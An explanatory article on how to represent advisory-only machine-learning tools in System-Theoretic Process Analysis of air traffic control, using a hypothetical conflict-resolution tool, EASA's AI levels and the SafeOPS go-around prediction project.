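# How to model advisory-only machine-learning tools in STPA of air traffic control

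## What are STPA and advisory-only tools?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out, before anything goes wrong, how a system could cause an accident. Analysts using older methods, such as fault tree analysis, look mainly for parts that fail and trace how one failure leads to the next. Analysts using STPA look for unsafe control, which can arise even when every part works as intended. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the accident theory behind STPA in 2004, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain the method in a handbook for practitioners. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes STPA for safety experts in *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024).

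An advisory-only tool is software that sends its output to a person and cannot send it directly to an aircraft. In air traffic control, the output might be a prediction or a proposed instruction that the person can use or ignore. Some of these tools use machine learning, so their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An STPA diagram shows things that control, things they control, and the commands and information that pass between them. An advisory-only tool does not clearly fit any of these categories, so the analyst has to decide where to draw it.

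### The control loop

The basic unit of STPA is a control loop. An STPA controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a machine, issues control actions to a process in pursuit of a goal and receives feedback about that process. The STPA controller uses this feedback and any other information it receives to form a process model, which is its beliefs about the state of the process. A control algorithm then selects the next control action based on those beliefs. In a person, the process model is a mental model and the control algorithm is decision-making, which training, procedures and experience shape.

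*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates the loop with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although every component worked as specified. The lander extended its legs during the descent, as planned, and the movement caused the sensors in its footpads to send a momentary signal to the computer. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut down the descent engines when, according to Leveson and Thomas, the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. In terms of the loop, misleading feedback produced a false process model ("on the ground"), and the control algorithm then issued the command that its designers had specified for a lander on the ground.

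The word "controller" has two meanings here. An STPA controller is anything that issues control actions, such as a flight crew, an autopilot or an airline's management. An air traffic controller is a person who keeps aircraft apart. Every air traffic controller on duty is also an STPA controller, but the analyst has to decide whether advisory software can be an STPA controller.

### The four steps of an analysis

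An analysis starts from losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as deaths or a damaged aircraft. The analyst then names the hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. The first hazard on their list, H-1, is that aircraft in flight violate the minimum separation standards, and it is the one that matters most in air traffic control. A hazard has to describe the system as a whole. "The air traffic controller is distracted" and "the software gives a wrong answer" are possible causes of a hazard, so they belong at the end of the analysis.

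The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Components with more authority appear higher on the page. Control actions run downward, feedback runs upward, and a third kind of arrow shows other information. In a simple aviation diagram, air traffic control sits above the flight crew, the crew above the aircraft's automation, and the automation above the aircraft's physical systems. An arrow from air traffic control to the crew means only that a way of sending instructions exists, not that the radio always works, that the instruction is right, or that the pilots will follow it.

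In the third step, the analyst examines each control action for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the STPA controller does not give it when safety requires it; gives it when it is dangerous; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each such case is an unsafe control action (UCA). For example, the air traffic controller gives no instruction while two aircraft converge at the same level. Only control actions go through this step. If the analyst has labelled an arrow as feedback or other information, its faults are examined in the next step, as possible causes of another component's UCA, so the label on an advisory tool's output determines when the analyst first examines the tool.

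The last step produces two types of loss scenario. The first type explains why a UCA would occur. The feedback may have been wrong, late or missing, the person may have misread correct feedback, the procedures may have been poor, or a machine may have broken down. The second type explains why a safe control action has no effect, for example because radio interference blots out half of the instruction. Engineers use both types to write requirements and change the design.

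STPA does not yield a probability, and ICAO cautions that it gives no precise guide to quantifying risk. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, and they do not allow an analyst to drop an unsafe control action (UCA) because a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may not work. An analyst must therefore work through what happens when a learned tool is wrong, even if its measured accuracy is good. The same applies when a person reviews the tool's advice, because that review is itself a safeguard and can fail.

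### What an air traffic controller does

An air traffic controller who handles cruising aircraft is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. A display shows each aircraft's position and level, using surveillance data that comes chiefly from radar. The controller must keep the aircraft apart while getting each one to the place and level at which the next sector expects it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course for new recruits at NATS, the main provider of air traffic services in the United Kingdom. Trainees on the course must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Either is enough, so one aircraft may pass directly over another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher.

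The air traffic controller does this by issuing clearances, which authorise or instruct a flight crew to do something, such as climb to a given level or turn to a given heading. The air traffic controller speaks the clearance over the radio, then listens for mistakes as the crew repeats it in what is called the readback. The crew carries out the clearance by hand or through the autopilot, and after a while the change shows on the display. In STPA terms, the clearance is a control action, and the feedback on it comes from the readback, which is evidence of what the crew heard, and later from the display, which is evidence of what the aircraft did.

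Pilots generally have to comply with a clearance, but they may refuse it when the safety of the flight requires it, and Leveson and Thomas point out that they keep final authority over their own aircraft. Since nobody on the ground flies the aircraft, "only the person acts" here means only that the air traffic controller can issue the clearance and the software has no way of doing so.

Good clearances also have to meet a higher standard than the separation minima. The NATS course teaches air traffic controllers to "ensure" separation, which means choosing clearances that would keep the aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. Carvell and colleagues put two experimental programs, Hawk and Falcon, through the course's simulator exercises. The assessor's comments recorded no loss of separation by either program, but the assessor graded both unsatisfactory on safety because several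 of their solutions depended on the flights going as predicted, with no margin for a change in the wind or a slow response from a pilot. A proposed clearance can therefore show enough separation on a plot of predicted paths and still be one that a well-trained air traffic controller should reject.

### Learned tools in 2025 and 2026

The clearest example in daily use is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator and air traffic provider, began using it around Washington on 21 September 2026. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it covered all 22 of the country's en route centers by 12 November. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as a form of machine learning that uses about 200 streams of data, including weather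 and airline schedules, to recommend routes and departure times. Specialists review every recommendation, and local facilities can reject any of them.

SMART is advisory, but it does not advise on separation. The head of the company that built it said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that its users are traffic managers, who oversee the whole airspace, and that air traffic controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, SMART is meant to cut delays and cancellations. A poor recommendation could send too many flights toward one sector, but several people would still come between that recommendation and any single clearance.

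Tools that deal with conflicts between particular aircraft are at an earlier stage. The European research project JARVIS has developed a digital assistant for conflict resolution, which it classes as artificial intelligence. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports a validation session in a test room at ENAC, the French civil aviation school. In Britain, Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes the agent managing aircraft in a simulation of London's airspace, so it is a simulated air traffic controller more than an adviser to a real one. NATS's *award winning ai research for the future of uk airspace* (2026) presents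 the project as long-term research.

ARGOS, a system under development at EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, resembles an advisory-only machine-learning tool but falls outside that category for two reasons. First, EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* says that it will propose the best conflict-free solutions to the air traffic controller, but will also carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic. Second, Carvell and colleagues say that it uses heuristics (rules of thumb in code) rather than state-of-the-art AI techniques. They noted in January 2026 that ARGOS was not yet in operation.

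Carvell and colleagues also claim more broadly that the tools now in operational use detect conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do. That may be too sweeping. In *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*, Woroch and Zingale (2019) wrote for the FAA that decision support tools help users evaluate, select and implement solutions, and that these tools are typically not fully accurate or reliable. Still, no learned tool seems to propose separation clearances to controllers in live traffic yet, so an analysis of such a tool has to start from an invented case.

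### Two aircraft and one proposed climb

Suppose that aircraft A and aircraft B are flying head-on at the same level, 75 nautical miles apart, each at 450 knots. A knot is one nautical mile an hour, so they close at 900 nautical miles an hour, or 15 a minute. They lose the 5-mile separation once they have used up the first 70 miles of the gap:

(75 − 5) ÷ 15 = 4⅔ minutes = 280 seconds

If neither changed course or level, they would meet 20 seconds after that. If one of them is at least 1,000 feet above the other by the 280-second mark, and they keep that gap until they are 5 miles apart again, hazard H-1 does not occur.

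The air traffic controller has a resolution tool, invented for this example, that uses a learned program to take in the traffic picture and propose one clearance for a pair of aircraft in conflict. Here, it displays the advisory "climb A by 1,000 feet". The air traffic controller can accept the advisory, edit it (for example, by choosing a different level or climbing B instead) or ignore it. Accepting it does not transmit it, so the crew of A hears of the climb only if the air traffic controller presses the transmit key and says it. The tool's calculation, the air traffic controller's own check, the radio call, the readback and the climb must all fit into the 280 seconds.

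Most of this example has an uncontroversial place in a control structure. The air traffic controller is an STPA controller, and the spoken clearance is the control action. The crews and their aircraft are the controlled process, and the display and the readback supply the feedback. The air traffic controller's process model should contain the belief that A and B are on course to lose separation, and the control algorithm is whatever leads him or her to choose a climb over a turn. But an analyst could draw the arrow from the resolution tool to the air traffic controller as a feedback channel, as an input to the air traffic controller's process model, or as the output of a second STPA controller.

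## Does a tool that only recommends exercise control?

The position of the resolution tool's arrow depends on whether the tool controls the air traffic controller. Leveson and Thomas explain what they mean by control in the section of their handbook called "How do I figure out who controls who?". The section contains three tests that an analyst can apply to any two components, based on goals, supervision and authority, but no formal definition of control.

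Under the strictest wording of the goal test, control involves purposeful decisions, and an STPA controller always gives a control action to achieve a goal. Feedback does not have to serve a goal. For example, a radar that reports aircraft A's level would send the same report whether or not anyone was trying to keep A away from aircraft B.

Control also typically involves supervision. An STPA controller monitors the components below it, has better information or a better ability to judge what they are doing, and guides them or intervenes to protect a higher-level goal. Finally, control is closely related to authority. Air traffic control has authority over pilots, who have none over it. Leveson and Thomas class a crew's emergency declaration as feedback, even though air traffic control has to respond to it.

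Influence alone is not control. A high-temperature signal may cause an STPA controller to turn on a fan, just as a command may cause a valve to open, but only the command is a control action. An instruction is still a control action if the recipient ignores it, and sometimes the recipient should ignore it to prevent a loss.

"Always", "typically" and "closely related" are claims of different strength, and Leveson and Thomas do not say which test takes precedence when the tests conflict. They expect many cases to be obvious, such as a computer that commands a valve, but an advisory-only tool is harder to classify.

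### The tests applied to the resolution tool

On a reasonable reading, the resolution tool passes the goal test. Before it displays "climb A by 1,000 feet", it selects that clearance over others, such as a climb for B or a turn, to keep the two aircraft apart. This can count as a goal even if the program has no purposes of its own, only a score that its developers chose. A stricter test would also rule out the automatic brake unit that Leveson and Thomas use as a worked example of an STPA controller. The brake unit has narrow responsibilities, such as braking when it detects a landing, while the flight crew has wider goals, such as avoiding a rough landing. The resolution tool's goal is similarly narrow, since it concerns one pair of aircraft while the air traffic controller manages a whole sector.

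The tool fails the authority test. The air traffic controller does not have to accept the advisory or even respond to it, whereas the crew of A generally has to comply with a clearance. The air traffic controller also keeps the responsibility. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes air traffic management as a system in which human operators bear ultimate responsibility for operational safety.

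An air traffic service provider could give a tool's advisories more authority without changing the software, by requiring air traffic controllers to follow every advisory unless they could record a reason not to. An advisory would then have something like the force of a clearance, and that force would come from the managers who wrote the procedure. So the analyst has to read the operating procedures as well as the software specification before deciding who has authority.

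The tool has some features of supervision but lacks others. It may have better information than the air traffic controller on some points, since it can calculate the time to loss of separation for many pairs of aircraft at once, and its proposals are a kind of guidance. But it monitors the aircraft, not what the controller does with the advisory, and it cannot intervene if the controller does nothing. A version that detected that no clearance had been issued and repeated the advisory with an alarm would come closer to supervising.

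Even if air traffic controllers accept 99 out of every 100 advisories, the tool is still giving advice rather than exercising control. This follows the same reasoning as the Handbook's warning about obedience, since an order is still an order when pilots often ignore it. The habit of accepting advisories matters a great deal to safety, but the analyst would deal with it in the loss scenarios.

This reasoning is weaker when the air traffic controller has neither the time nor the information to judge an advisory. The tool has then in effect made the choice, even though the air traffic controller has the authority to decide. An analyst who gives most weight to authority will still treat the output as advice, but one who gives most weight to purposeful decisions has a reason to model the tool as an STPA controller. The Handbook does not settle this disagreement.

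### Control in the other direction

The tests give much more consistent results for the air traffic controller's control of the tool. He or she may be able to configure it (for example, by setting how far ahead it looks for conflicts), reject its advisories or switch it off. The air traffic controller does these things to keep the sector safe, has authority over the tool, and judges its output against a wider view of the traffic. Similarly, Leveson and Thomas make the flight crew responsible for configuring the automatic brake unit, monitoring the braking, and disabling the unit if it malfunctions.

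Some of these powers may belong to other people. If only a supervisor or an engineer can change the settings, that control action comes from them. Rejecting an advisory may not be a control action on the tool. If the software doesn't use the rejection, pressing "reject" only clears the display. Switching the tool off is more clearly a control action, because it changes what the tool does next.

Each responsibility also creates a need for information. Leveson and Thomas reason that if a crew must disable the brake unit when it malfunctions, the crew needs to know about the malfunction, and they suggest feedback about faults in the unit. This is harder to arrange for a learned tool, because a program that proposes a bad climb may be running as its developers built it, with no fault to report. An air traffic controller who has to decide when to stop using the tool therefore needs evidence about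 the quality of its advice, as well as an indicator that shows whether it is on.

### Three ways to draw the tool

Leveson's 2004 working paper, *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, distinguishes automation that issues control commands directly from automation that only assists human decision-making (Figure 5). The resolution tool has the assisting role because the air traffic controller issues every clearance.

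Leveson cites a theorem of systems theory that any effective controller must contain a model of what it controls. In STPA, this process model covers how the process variables should relate to one another, the current state of the process, and how that state can change. The resolution tool appears to contain something of this sort, since it takes in the positions of A and B and selects a clearance for them. But having a model is not enough to make the tool a controller. A weather forecasting program, for example, can have an elaborate model of the atmosphere without controlling anything.

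Leveson adds that a person who monitors or supervises automation needs a model of both the automation and the process. The air traffic controller needs to know where A and B are going and what the tool leaves out. If the tool has no data on the level at which the next sector expects A, a climb that solves the conflict may create work or a new conflict a few minutes later. According to Leveson, people often do not understand how the automation they work with operates, and this has contributed to many major accidents.

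Her distinction tells the analyst that the tool assists, but it does not tell the analyst which arrow to draw. There are three options:

- The analyst can draw the tool as a feedback channel. Its output then runs upward to the air traffic controller alongside the radar display and the readback, as information about the aircraft.
- The analyst can draw the output as an input to the air traffic controller's process model, using the "other information" arrow. The tool is then a source of advice outside the feedback loop, rather like a colleague at the next desk.
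- The analyst can draw the tool as an STPA controller. The advisory then becomes a control action, and the air traffic controller becomes something that the tool at least partly controls.

Leveson's working paper provides some support for the last option, because it treats collision-avoidance advisories to pilots as control actions even though the pilots have to carry them out. Leveson and Thomas say that mislabelling an arrow usually has little effect on the results.

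In all three options, the analyst can keep the air traffic controller's control actions on the tool, such as switching it off. The arrow that carries the advice is harder to model. One physical connection may carry several kinds of message, and Leveson and Thomas recommend labels that state the type of information, such as "wheel speed", instead of vague ones such as "status". For the resolution tool, "predicted time to loss of separation" and "proposed clearance" are more useful labels than "tool output", because the analyst may have reason to treat the two kinds of message differently.

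### From an alert to an automatic action

An advisory-only tool does not have to propose a clearance. The table shows six forms its output could take for aircraft A and B. The last two use data link, which carries written messages between the ground and the cockpit.

| Form of output | What the display shows | What the air traffic controller must do before a crew receives a clearance |
|---|---|---|
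| Alert | "Conflict: A and B" | Choose a clearance and speak it |
| Prediction | "A and B lose separation in 280 seconds" | Choose a clearance and speak it |
| Ranked options | "1. Climb A; 2. Climb B; 3. Turn A" | Choose from the list or elsewhere, and speak the clearance |
| Single proposal | "Climb A by 1,000 feet" | Accept or edit the proposal, or replace it, and speak the clearance |
| Prefilled data-link message | A written climb instruction to A, ready to send | Press "send" |
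| Action unless vetoed | The same message with a 15-second countdown | Nothing |

An alert and a prediction leave the choice of clearance to the air traffic controller, so they resemble the high-temperature signal in the Handbook. They can still strongly influence what the air traffic controller does. An air traffic controller who sees "280 seconds" will probably attend to A and B before other aircraft, and may act too late if the true figure is 180 seconds.

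A ranked list comes closer to a decision, since the software has compared several actions and put one first. It also affects the choice by what it omits. If a climb for B is the safest clearance but is not on the list, the air traffic controller has to think of it unaided. Software can also present options without ranking them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool in an electricity transmission operator's control room that gives evidence for and against a range of actions. They contrast this with recommendations that an operator can only accept or reject, and say it mitigates both excessive and insufficient reliance. However, software that generates the options and the evidence still affects which actions the operator considers.

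When the software proposes a single clearance, it has selected the aircraft, the manoeuvre and the number of feet. The goal test points most clearly toward control in this case. The authority test gives the same result as it did for the alert, because the air traffic controller may still ignore the output.

A prefilled message contains nothing more than a single proposal does, but it removes a task. An air traffic controller who speaks a clearance has to say the aircraft's callsign and the new level, and may notice in doing so that one of them is wrong. Pressing "send" requires less involvement with the content. The tool is still advisory-only if the software cannot press "send" itself. The shared equipment does not change this, because Leveson and Thomas treat the control structure as a functional model, in which the physical medium does not determine whether something is a command.

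The tool gains its own path to the aircraft when the system sends the message unless the air traffic controller vetoes it. An analyst can find this point by asking what happens if the air traffic controller does nothing. With any of the first five forms, the crews receive no clearance, and A and B continue toward each other. With a veto, A's crew receives the climb instruction after 15 seconds, even if the air traffic controller was talking to another aircraft and never read it. A longer countdown allows more time for checking, but the aircraft also get closer during it. Closing at 15 nautical miles a minute, A and B come 3¾ miles closer during a 15-second countdown and 15 miles closer during a 60-second one.

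The air traffic controller may still have authority over this kind of tool, as a flight crew does over an automatic brake unit that can act without a new command. The analyst would place the tool below the air traffic controller and above the crew, and treat the climb instruction as the tool's own control action. A right of veto therefore keeps a person in charge of the tool but does not make it advisory-only.

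Some tools, such as EUROCONTROL's ARGOS, are meant to either recommend actions or carry them out automatically, depending on the conditions. Because an arrow in a control structure means a mechanism exists, the analyst should include ARGOS's path to the aircraft even when examining a daytime shift on which nobody plans to use it. Otherwise the analysis would miss the possibility of someone selecting the automatic mode by mistake.

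Another complication arises when a second program also uses the advisory. Suppose the resolution tool sends "climb A by 1,000 feet" both to the air traffic controller's display and to a separate program that predicts conflicts. If that program includes the climb in A's predicted trajectory, it may remove the warning about A and B before anyone has spoken to the crew. The tool still has no control path to the aircraft, but it has changed the air traffic controller's other source of information. Anyone who checked the advisory against the conflict display would find that the two agree, but this would not help confirm the advisory, because the conflict prediction was already based on it.

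If a resolution tool also sends its advisories to a second machine that can transmit clearances, the tool has an indirect path to the aircraft and is no longer advisory-only. The same output can be advice to an air traffic controller, who can weigh and reject it, and a control action to a program that accepts every advisory as an instruction. The analyst needs to follow every copy of the advisory to its last recipient, including any that engineers added after the tool entered service.

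### Where EASA draws the line

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates aviation safety in Europe, also classifies artificial intelligence by the role it leaves to people. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence and invited comments until 12 August. In September, EASA (2026) summarised its four levels in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors:

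- Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without direct interaction with the end user and without a link to decision-making.
- Level 1 systems support a person's acquisition of information, analysis or decision-making.
- Level 2 systems cooperate or collaborate with people and perform automatic decisions or actions under human oversight.
- Level 3 systems may operate with limited or no real-time human intervention.

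The resolution tool fits Level 1 because it supports a decision but takes no automatic action. The same is true of a tool that displays an alert, a prediction or a list of options. A tool that acts unless vetoed would be at Level 2 or above. EASA does not ask whether a proposed climb is feedback, other information or a control action, so Level 1 covers outputs that an STPA analyst might label differently.

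The boundary is less clear for a prefilled message. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) matches EASA's sublevels to the automation levels of SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management. In its table, a person at Level 1B receives decision support and implements the action, with or without help from the system. At Level 2A, the person validates the proposed solution or finds a different one, and the system implements the action under the person's direction. With the resolution tool, the air traffic controller can accept or replace the proposal, as at 2A, but has to issue the clearance personally, as at 1B. Although the crew would receive the same message either way, the prefilled message is at 1B if a "send" button counts as help with implementation, and at 2A if it counts as a direction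 to the system.

Stroeve and colleagues leave the person with full authority up to and including Level 2A. At Level 2B, the person has partial authority. The system selects and implements solutions, and the person overrides those that seem inappropriate. They therefore draw the line on authority between messages a person sends and actions a person can veto, which is also where a tool stops being advisory-only.

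EASA's own wording is less precise about where authority begins to shift. EASA (2024) described the automatic decisions of Level 2 systems as an advance in their "authority level", without separating 2A from 2B. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay that summarises the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that people keep full control throughout Level 2 but also that the level involves a "progressive release of partial authority". In both accounts, the shift comes after Level 1. An analyst can use the level as a first indication of who has authority, but still has to trace the path to the aircraft.

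EASA considers more than a tool's level when deciding how much scrutiny it needs. For AI-based tools that approved organisations use, it says qualification may be unnecessary if someone fully and independently verifies the output. Where people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a standard that matches the risk. A controller who accepts "climb A by 1,000 feet" after a glance at the display has full authority over the clearance but has not independently verified it. To do that, the controller would have to work out the conflict without the tool, within the same 280 seconds.

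## What if the tool is modeled as a feedback channel?

In this model, the resolution tool is a sensor that processes its data before passing them on. Information about A and B travels from the aircraft through the surveillance equipment to the tool, then to the air traffic controller's display.

A tool modeled as a feedback channel gets no row in the table of unsafe control actions. It may not have a box in the diagram when the analyst fills in that table, because Leveson and Thomas usually leave sensors out until the last step of the analysis. The analyst considers the tool's faults only in that step, as possible causes of an unsafe or missing clearance.

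### Sensor problems in a learned tool

The Handbook's examples of sensors are physical devices, such as wheel-speed sensors, but each problem the Handbook lists has a counterpart in a learned tool.

| Problem with a sensor | Counterpart in a learned tool | Example with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| It does not send the information | The program misses a pair in conflict | The tool has both positions but displays nothing |
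| It sends the information, but the STPA controller does not receive it | The output is lost on the way to the display | A network fault drops the advisory |
| It responds late | Processing takes too long | After a 20-second calculation, "280 seconds" appears when 260 remain |
| It is inaccurate in unanticipated conditions | The traffic is unlike the training data | The tool overestimates how fast A can climb, having seen few aircraft of that type |
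| It degrades, or changes over time | Accuracy falls after an airspace change | B is on a route that opened after the training |
| Its design does not provide for the information | The display omits the uncertainty | "280 seconds" appears, but not that the true figure could be 200 |
| It reports correct but misleading information | The output is true only within limits that the display omits | A tool that looks four minutes ahead shows no conflict, which is true for the next 240 seconds |

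The entry on change over time applies differently to a learned program than to a physical sensor. A sensor wears out, and an engineer can find the problem by testing it. A learned program can stay unchanged while the routes change. Testing the software won't reveal this problem, so someone has to compare the program's output with recent traffic.

*STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) offers a more systematic way to search for these problems. It separates unsafe control actions that occur despite adequate feedback from those that occur because feedback was inadequate. It also applies the four types of unsafe control action to feedback itself, which can be missing, present when it should not be, mistimed, or applied for too long. The last type is easy to overlook with an advisory. "Climb A by 1,000 feet" may be sound when it appears but dangerous a minute later if it is still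 displayed after another aircraft has moved into the level above. An analyst who models the tool as feedback can therefore still check it for all four types, but later in the analysis.

### Two loss scenarios

Leveson and Thomas consider a scenario with wrong feedback incomplete until the analyst explains why the feedback was wrong given the true state of the aircraft, since nobody can prevent bad feedback without knowing its cause. The two scenarios below roughly follow their format for the running example.

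UCA-1: The air traffic controller gives no clearance to A or B while they are on course to lose separation [H-1].

In Scenario 1 for UCA-1, A and B are flying head-on at the same level. The air traffic controller gives no clearance because he or she believes that no pair in the sector needs attention. The tool has displayed no advisory for A and B. The radar display shows both aircraft correctly, but the air traffic controller is busy with other traffic and has not compared them. The tool received both positions and classed the pair as safe because B is on a route that opened after the developers collected the training data. In those data, aircraft in B's position always turned away before they came near A's route. As a result, A and B lose separation after 280 seconds [H-1].

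UCA-2: The air traffic controller clears A to climb 1,000 feet when aircraft C is about to cross A's path at the higher level [H-1].

Scenario 2 for UCA-2: The air traffic controller clears A to climb because he or she believes the level above A is free. The tool has displayed "climb A by 1,000 feet", which would resolve the conflict with B. The tool's calculation left out C because its developers designed it to include only aircraft already inside the sector, and C was still a minute from the boundary. The air traffic controller checked A against B on the radar display but did not look at the traffic about to arrive. As a result, A climbs into C's path and the two aircraft lose separation [H-1].

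An engineer could turn each scenario into a requirement. The first is to measure the tool's accuracy again before any route change takes effect, and the second is that the tool include aircraft approaching the sector.

### SafeOPS and the prediction of go-arounds

SafeOPS, a European research project from 2021 to 2022, developed a machine-learning tool that fits the feedback model well. It predicted go-arounds for tower controllers. In a go-around, an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away.

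A go-around is a standard manoeuvre, but it can cause trouble when another aircraft has just taken off from the same runway and the two routes conflict. The crew has to fly the aircraft before reporting the go-around. Humm and Abate (2022), in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, write that the controller may not learn of it until several tens of seconds after it began. A good prediction would supply that feedback before the manoeuvre started.

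Beller, Kurth and colleagues (2022) list the program's inputs in *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept*. Aircraft broadcasts supplied speed, altitude, rate of descent and deviation from the correct approach path. Airport weather reports supplied wind, visibility and cloud height. The program also used data on recent traffic, including the number of go-arounds in the past hour and the time to the aircraft in front. The researchers had nearly two years of data from two airports, one of them Munich, where 646 of 227,044 approaches ended in a go-around.

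They measured accuracy at set distances from the runway. Precision is the share of predicted go-arounds that happened, and recall is the share of actual go-arounds that the program predicted.

| Distance from runway (nautical miles) | Munich: precision | Munich: recall | Other airport: precision | Other airport: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 34% | 89% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 21% | 91% | 25% |
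| 6 | 91% | 8% | 78% | 21% |
| 8 | 70% | 5% | 90% | 15% |

At Munich's rate, 100,000 approaches would include about 285 go-arounds. Based on the four-mile figures, the program would predict about 60 of them, miss about 225 and raise about 9 false alerts. In the Handbook's terms, its main weakness is missing feedback.

Some of the reasons lie in the inputs. Humm and Abate note that broadcast data came roughly every 10 seconds and weather reports only every 20 minutes. The inputs also gave no sign that air traffic control was about to order a go-around, for example because of a blocked runway, so the program could at best predict go-arounds that crews started themselves. This is a clear case of a sensor that is not designed to provide the information needed.

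The program appears far better at predicting landings mostly because landings are so common. When it predicted no go-around at four miles from Munich, the aircraft landed 99.77% of the time, compared with a base rate of 99.72%. The 2022 report by Beller and colleagues therefore warns controllers not to treat the absence of an alert as a reason to clear another aircraft for take-off.

### What air traffic controllers did with the predictions

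The project team interviewed nine air traffic controllers for four hours each and showed them animations of the tool based on real traffic. Humm and Abate report that the controllers wanted a simple alert, as early as possible. They found percentages hard to interpret, and could mistake a number beside an aircraft's callsign for part of the callsign. Some thought a change of colour at a set threshold would be enough.

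This conflicts with the analysis above. A display that turns red at a threshold doesn't show whether a go-around is likely or nearly certain, and missing uncertainty is a feedback problem. But the display's intended users had little time to read anything more. Humm and Abate therefore chose to show only highly likely go-arounds, giving up some warning time for accuracy. The participants seem to have accepted this tradeoff. CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* (2022) reports that they could tolerate missed go-arounds as long as the predicted ones carried 90% confidence.

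*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project then tried the idea in a simple simulation with five air traffic controllers. One aircraft was approaching in poor visibility while another waited to take off ahead of it. The researchers programmed the alerts in advance, some true and some false, rather than running the learned program. Each alert appeared when the arriving aircraft was 2, 4 or 6 nautical miles from the runway. In the true cases the go-around began at 0.9 nautical miles, so the alerts gave about 30, 80 and 135 seconds of warning at the simulated approach speed.

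The two-mile alert came too late, because the departing aircraft already had its take-off clearance. With or without the alert, the two aircraft came within about 2 nautical miles of each other, below the minimum of 3, with too little vertical separation.

At four miles, the departing aircraft was on the runway but had no take-off clearance. The air traffic controllers kept it there and, because it was blocking the runway, ordered the arriving aircraft to go around. The two aircraft then stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically whenever they were within 3 miles of each other. After a six-mile alert, the air traffic controllers kept the departing aircraft off the runway and let the arriving aircraft continue its approach, which also preserved separation if the arriving aircraft went around.

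False alerts did not worsen any of the separation measures, but at six miles they caused the airport to lose one opportunity for a departure, and at four miles they caused an aircraft that would have landed to go around.

These results show what controllers might do with a prediction, but they are weak evidence of how safe it would be to use one. The trial had five participants, two simulated aircraft and one set of conditions, and the researchers presumed that the participants were willing to use the predictions. Because so few trials with people were possible, Beller, Özer and colleagues (*Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling*, 2024) went on to assess the new procedures with a statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events.

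### Checking a prediction and checking a proposal

SafeOPS's output is easy to accept as feedback because it is about the aircraft. The output is a prediction, which fits the process model because Leveson and Thomas include beliefs about future states in it. Every approach ends in either a landing or a go-around, so the researchers could compare each prediction with the recorded outcome.

That comparison is straightforward only if nobody has acted on the prediction. In the four-mile trial, the false alert led to a go-around just as the true one did, so an engineer who later read the log would count both predictions as correct. According to the 2022 report, it is "not trivial" to classify an alert once the air traffic controller has responded to it. A tool's measured precision could therefore rise after it enters service even if the tool has not improved.

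A correct conflict prediction can look like a false alarm if the air traffic controller acts on it. For example, if the tool predicts that A and B will lose separation in 280 seconds and the controller clears A to climb in response, the aircraft stay apart. An analyst can correct for this by using the recorded tracks up to the moment of the clearance to calculate where A and B would have gone without it. This extra step makes the prediction harder to check, but it is still either right or wrong about the traffic.

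"Climb A by 1,000 feet" has no such fact to match. In Scenario 2, the advisory contained no information about C, so it was not a false report about C. The air traffic controller supplied the false belief that the level above A was free. The climb was wrong because of where C was going, and calling the advisory "inaccurate feedback" would not tell an engineer what to fix.

Two proposals can also differ without either being wrong. Humm and Abate mention MAHALO, a project with two versions of a conflict resolution tool. One aimed for efficient solutions, such as ones that save fuel, and the other imitated how air traffic controllers solve conflicts. For the same pair of aircraft, one version might propose that the first aircraft climb and the other that the second aircraft turn, and both clearances might be safe.

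The outcome also doesn't show whether a proposal was good. If the air traffic controller accepts the climb and C happens to slow down, all three aircraft stay apart, but the climb was still a poor choice. If the controller rejects the climb, nobody sees what it would have led to. The assessor of the experimental programs Hawk and Falcon likewise had to judge margins as well as outcomes.

If the SafeOPS display had read "hold the departure" instead of predicting a go-around, about 13 in every 100 of these advisories would have concerned an aircraft that was going to land, based on the Munich figures for four miles. Those 13 would be errors if judged as predictions, but they may have been sound as proposals, because holding a departure can be the right decision when there is an 87% chance of a go-around.

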